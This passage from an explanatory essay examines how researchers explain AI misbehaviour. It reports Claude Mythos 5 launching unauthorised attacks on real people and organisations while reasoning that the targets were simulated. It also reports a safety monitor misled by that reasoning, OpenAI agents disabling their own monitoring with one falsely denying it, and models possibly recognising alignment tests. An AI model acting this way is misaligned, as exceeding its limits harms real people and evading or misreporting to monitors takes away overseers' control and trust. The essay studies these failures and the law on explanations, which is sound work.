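The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it seemed to have permission, and hardly at all on further evidence that the target was real. Anthropic could establish this without identifying a circuit in the model or a cause in its training.

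Claude Mythos 5's behaviour was harder to explain. At one important point in its record, adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without the evidence. If a belief that the target was simulated had been controlling its behaviour, so much extra doubt should have changed how often it went ahead. The model did stop using its original approach when a line in the record stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

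Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without its context. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model had clearly done so for only about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap could arise because the researchers asked the copies directly, which might have prompted them to think harder. But in 72% of cases, the original model had described the evidence as part of a simulation rather than ignoring the question.

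Much of what looks like self-justification might have a less psychological explanation, which is that the model tends to continue whatever the recent text has been doing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning.

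Evidence from inside the model was inconclusive. Natural language autoencoders gave descriptions suggesting that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called it simulated. The model may have had doubts it did not express, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treated the result as only weakly suggestive.

#### Looking for a cause in training

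Anthropic then searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning. Milder forms had occurred in about 3.4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had been rewarding the habit, it would probably have become more common. More training on aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, which may explain why newer models do better. Anthropic could not find a single root cause or explain why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

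It had stronger evidence about a related behaviour. Researchers had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged it to exploit flaws in its rewards. In a simplified simulation of another company's incident, this version carried out an attack in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary Claude models tested did so. This shows that such training can lead to attacks, but not that it caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

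#### One outcome and a tendency

Another model in the incidents stopped attacking after it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never did so with a fictitious company name. "It stopped because it realised the company was real" is therefore a less complete and less reassuring explanation than it sounds.

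The name therefore made a difference, and the explanation of that one outcome may be correct. But it would be badly misleading as a guide to what the model tends to do.

Accepting a model's own explanation can also weaken a safeguard. Anthropic tested a monitoring system on the Mythos 5 record, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the chain of thought led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the system flagged about 50%.

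### Replaying a test with changed facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) set out to examine how alignment failures contributed to it.

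The full technical report is by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They wanted to know whether the model had acted as it did because it thought the people it targeted were simulated, and whether it had good reason to think so. Their experiment went as follows:

1. Take the record of the most serious run, just before a harmful action, and have the model summarise its work so far. (Models routinely do this on long tasks, when the full record would no longer fit.)
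2. Edit the summary to add facts, such as that the person concerned was real and had nothing to do with the test.
3. Let the model continue from the edited summary, with simulated tools and no internet access.
4. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask whether continuing would harm anyone.
5. Compare what the model does with what it says.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

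These results count against the simple explanation that the model attacked because it had not realised that it could harm people. But the model may not have made the same judgement while it was working, since a direct question may prompt it to consider harm that it would otherwise not think about. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

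The results also seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a blunt statement stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route. Placement might explain the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest output and AISI put its warning in a summary. That would fit the momentum effect, but the incidents also differed in other ways.

#### Mistakes in one direction

Like Anthropic, Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the person was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file as evidence that the person was an AI agent, though a human programmer using AI tools would also have that file. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes, so lack of ability was probably not the cause. Carelessness should produce mistakes in both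 directions, but all the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would allow the task to continue.

That is a good argument, although the person was real. Researchers may find it harder to notice a bad argument for a conclusion they know to be true.

The researchers next tested whether the behaviour was specific to one incident, using 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an unauthorised attack in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The newer model might be better aligned, or better at recognising alignment tests. Mythos 5 suggested it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

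Anthropic faced the same problem with Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the newer models' awareness of being tested would be one way to investigate it.

AISI's explanation is psychological, supported by numerical evidence from experiments that changed what the model could read. It doesn't describe the mechanism. AISI suspects that training favoured completing tasks, but lacked the information about training needed to test this. Anthropic had that information and still found no root cause, so access to the records may not be enough to find one.

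### An explanation OpenAI did not accept

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two AI agents doing routine engineering work inside the company had weakened its systems for monitoring misbehaviour, and that one of them then falsely denied it. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

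That arguably explains what each agent did, but OpenAI did not think the explanation was good enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that "we don’t yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

OpenAI lacks an explanation of the tendency behind the two cases. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have been inclined to evade monitoring in particular. OpenAI also raised the possibility of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent is too determined to finish its task. The agents' stated reasoning is compatible with all three explanations. Even the false denial does not decide between them, because an agent that had handed part of the job to another agent could be wrong about what happened.

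Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to compare pairs of tests, replay the agents' decisions from the same point, and examine their internal activations. A pair of tests might ask an agent to do the same job twice, with a safety monitor in the way in one version and an equally inconvenient but unimportant tool in the other. Suppose the agent removes the monitor in 30% of runs. If it also removes the other tool in 30%, over-persistence would be a good explanation. If it removes the other tool in only 5%, something about the monitor must matter. (These numbers are invented.)

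Before the results were available, OpenAI updated an automated reviewer to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring, which could help whatever the agents' reasons were. Knowing the reason would still be valuable, because clearer instructions might be enough for an agent that had misunderstood but could teach an evasive agent what to avoid.

### What a person is entitled to know

The law has to consider people who cannot run experiments on a model. EU data protection law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice clarified what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

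The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling a person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which will weigh the interests on both sides.

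Suppose our soup seller applies for a loan and an automated system refuses the application. The lender could tell the seller, "You were refused because of two missed payments last year. Without those, you would have got the loan." This explanation is qualitative and describes neither the model's parts nor its training. It may serve the applicant better than a perfect circuit diagram of the model, because the applicant can check whether the missed payments are theirs and know what to change.

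But the explanation must be true of the system that made the decision, and even a true explanation can be selective. If the soup seller would also have got the loan with a different address, a lender that mentions only the payments has given a correct counterfactual but hidden a reason to suspect discrimination. An authority investigating the lender would need to know how the system treats many applicants.

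Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the organisation used the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a human made the final decision.

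Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for the kinds that Article 86 covers. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 itself, but if the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply, it is unclear which systems Article 86 applies to.

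Neither right would help the soup seller find out why a chatbot called their plan brilliant, because the chatbot was giving an opinion, not making a decision about them.

### The weakest account that will do

A modest explanation is enough for some purposes, provided it is true. To fix a fault, a developer needs to know of a change it can make that will remove the fault. To predict behaviour in new conditions, someone has to know what the behaviour depends on, which means testing similar conditions. Anthropic's replays give some reason to expect that a clear prohibition would stop Opus 4.7 in a similar exercise. Mythos 5's answers to questions about harm would have been a poor basis for predicting its behaviour.

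Showing that a model has no hidden aims is much more demanding. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the 8% rate was enough to show that its tests had missed something. A rate of 0% would not have shown that nothing was hidden, because the method might have left some awareness in place. One good piece of evidence is enough to find a hidden aim, but ruling out all of them requires an explanation complete enough that none could go undetected. That is the best reason to pursue the complete understanding that Gao wants.

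Scientists need explanations that apply beyond a single model or incident. These explanations can cite mechanisms, laws or training histories, as long as they make predictions that could fail. The experiments on insecure code meet this standard without describing the model's internal parts, because results from the comparison models could have shown that the proposed cause was wrong.

| Purpose | Weakest account that serves it | Example | When it is not enough |
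|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a fault | A tested claim that a particular change removes the fault | Withdrawing the GPT-4o update | The developer wants to keep part of what it removed |
| Predicting behaviour in new conditions | A qualitative account of what the behaviour depends on, tested in similar conditions | Opus 4.7 responds to a lack of permission | Causes pull in opposite directions, so the prediction needs amounts |
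| Assurance against hidden aims | A mechanistic account complete enough to rule out the aims in question | None yet for a large model; the Sonnet 4.5 test could only reveal a problem | The account leaves out parts of the model that could affect its aims |
| A person's right to reasons | A short, true statement of which personal data mattered and what would have changed the result | Two missed payments led to the refusal of a loan | An authority needs to check for discrimination across many people |
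| Science | An account of any kind that covers more than one case and survives a test it could have failed | Training on insecure code causes misalignment only when the examples show an assistant harming its users | The account has to extend to kinds of model that nobody has tested |
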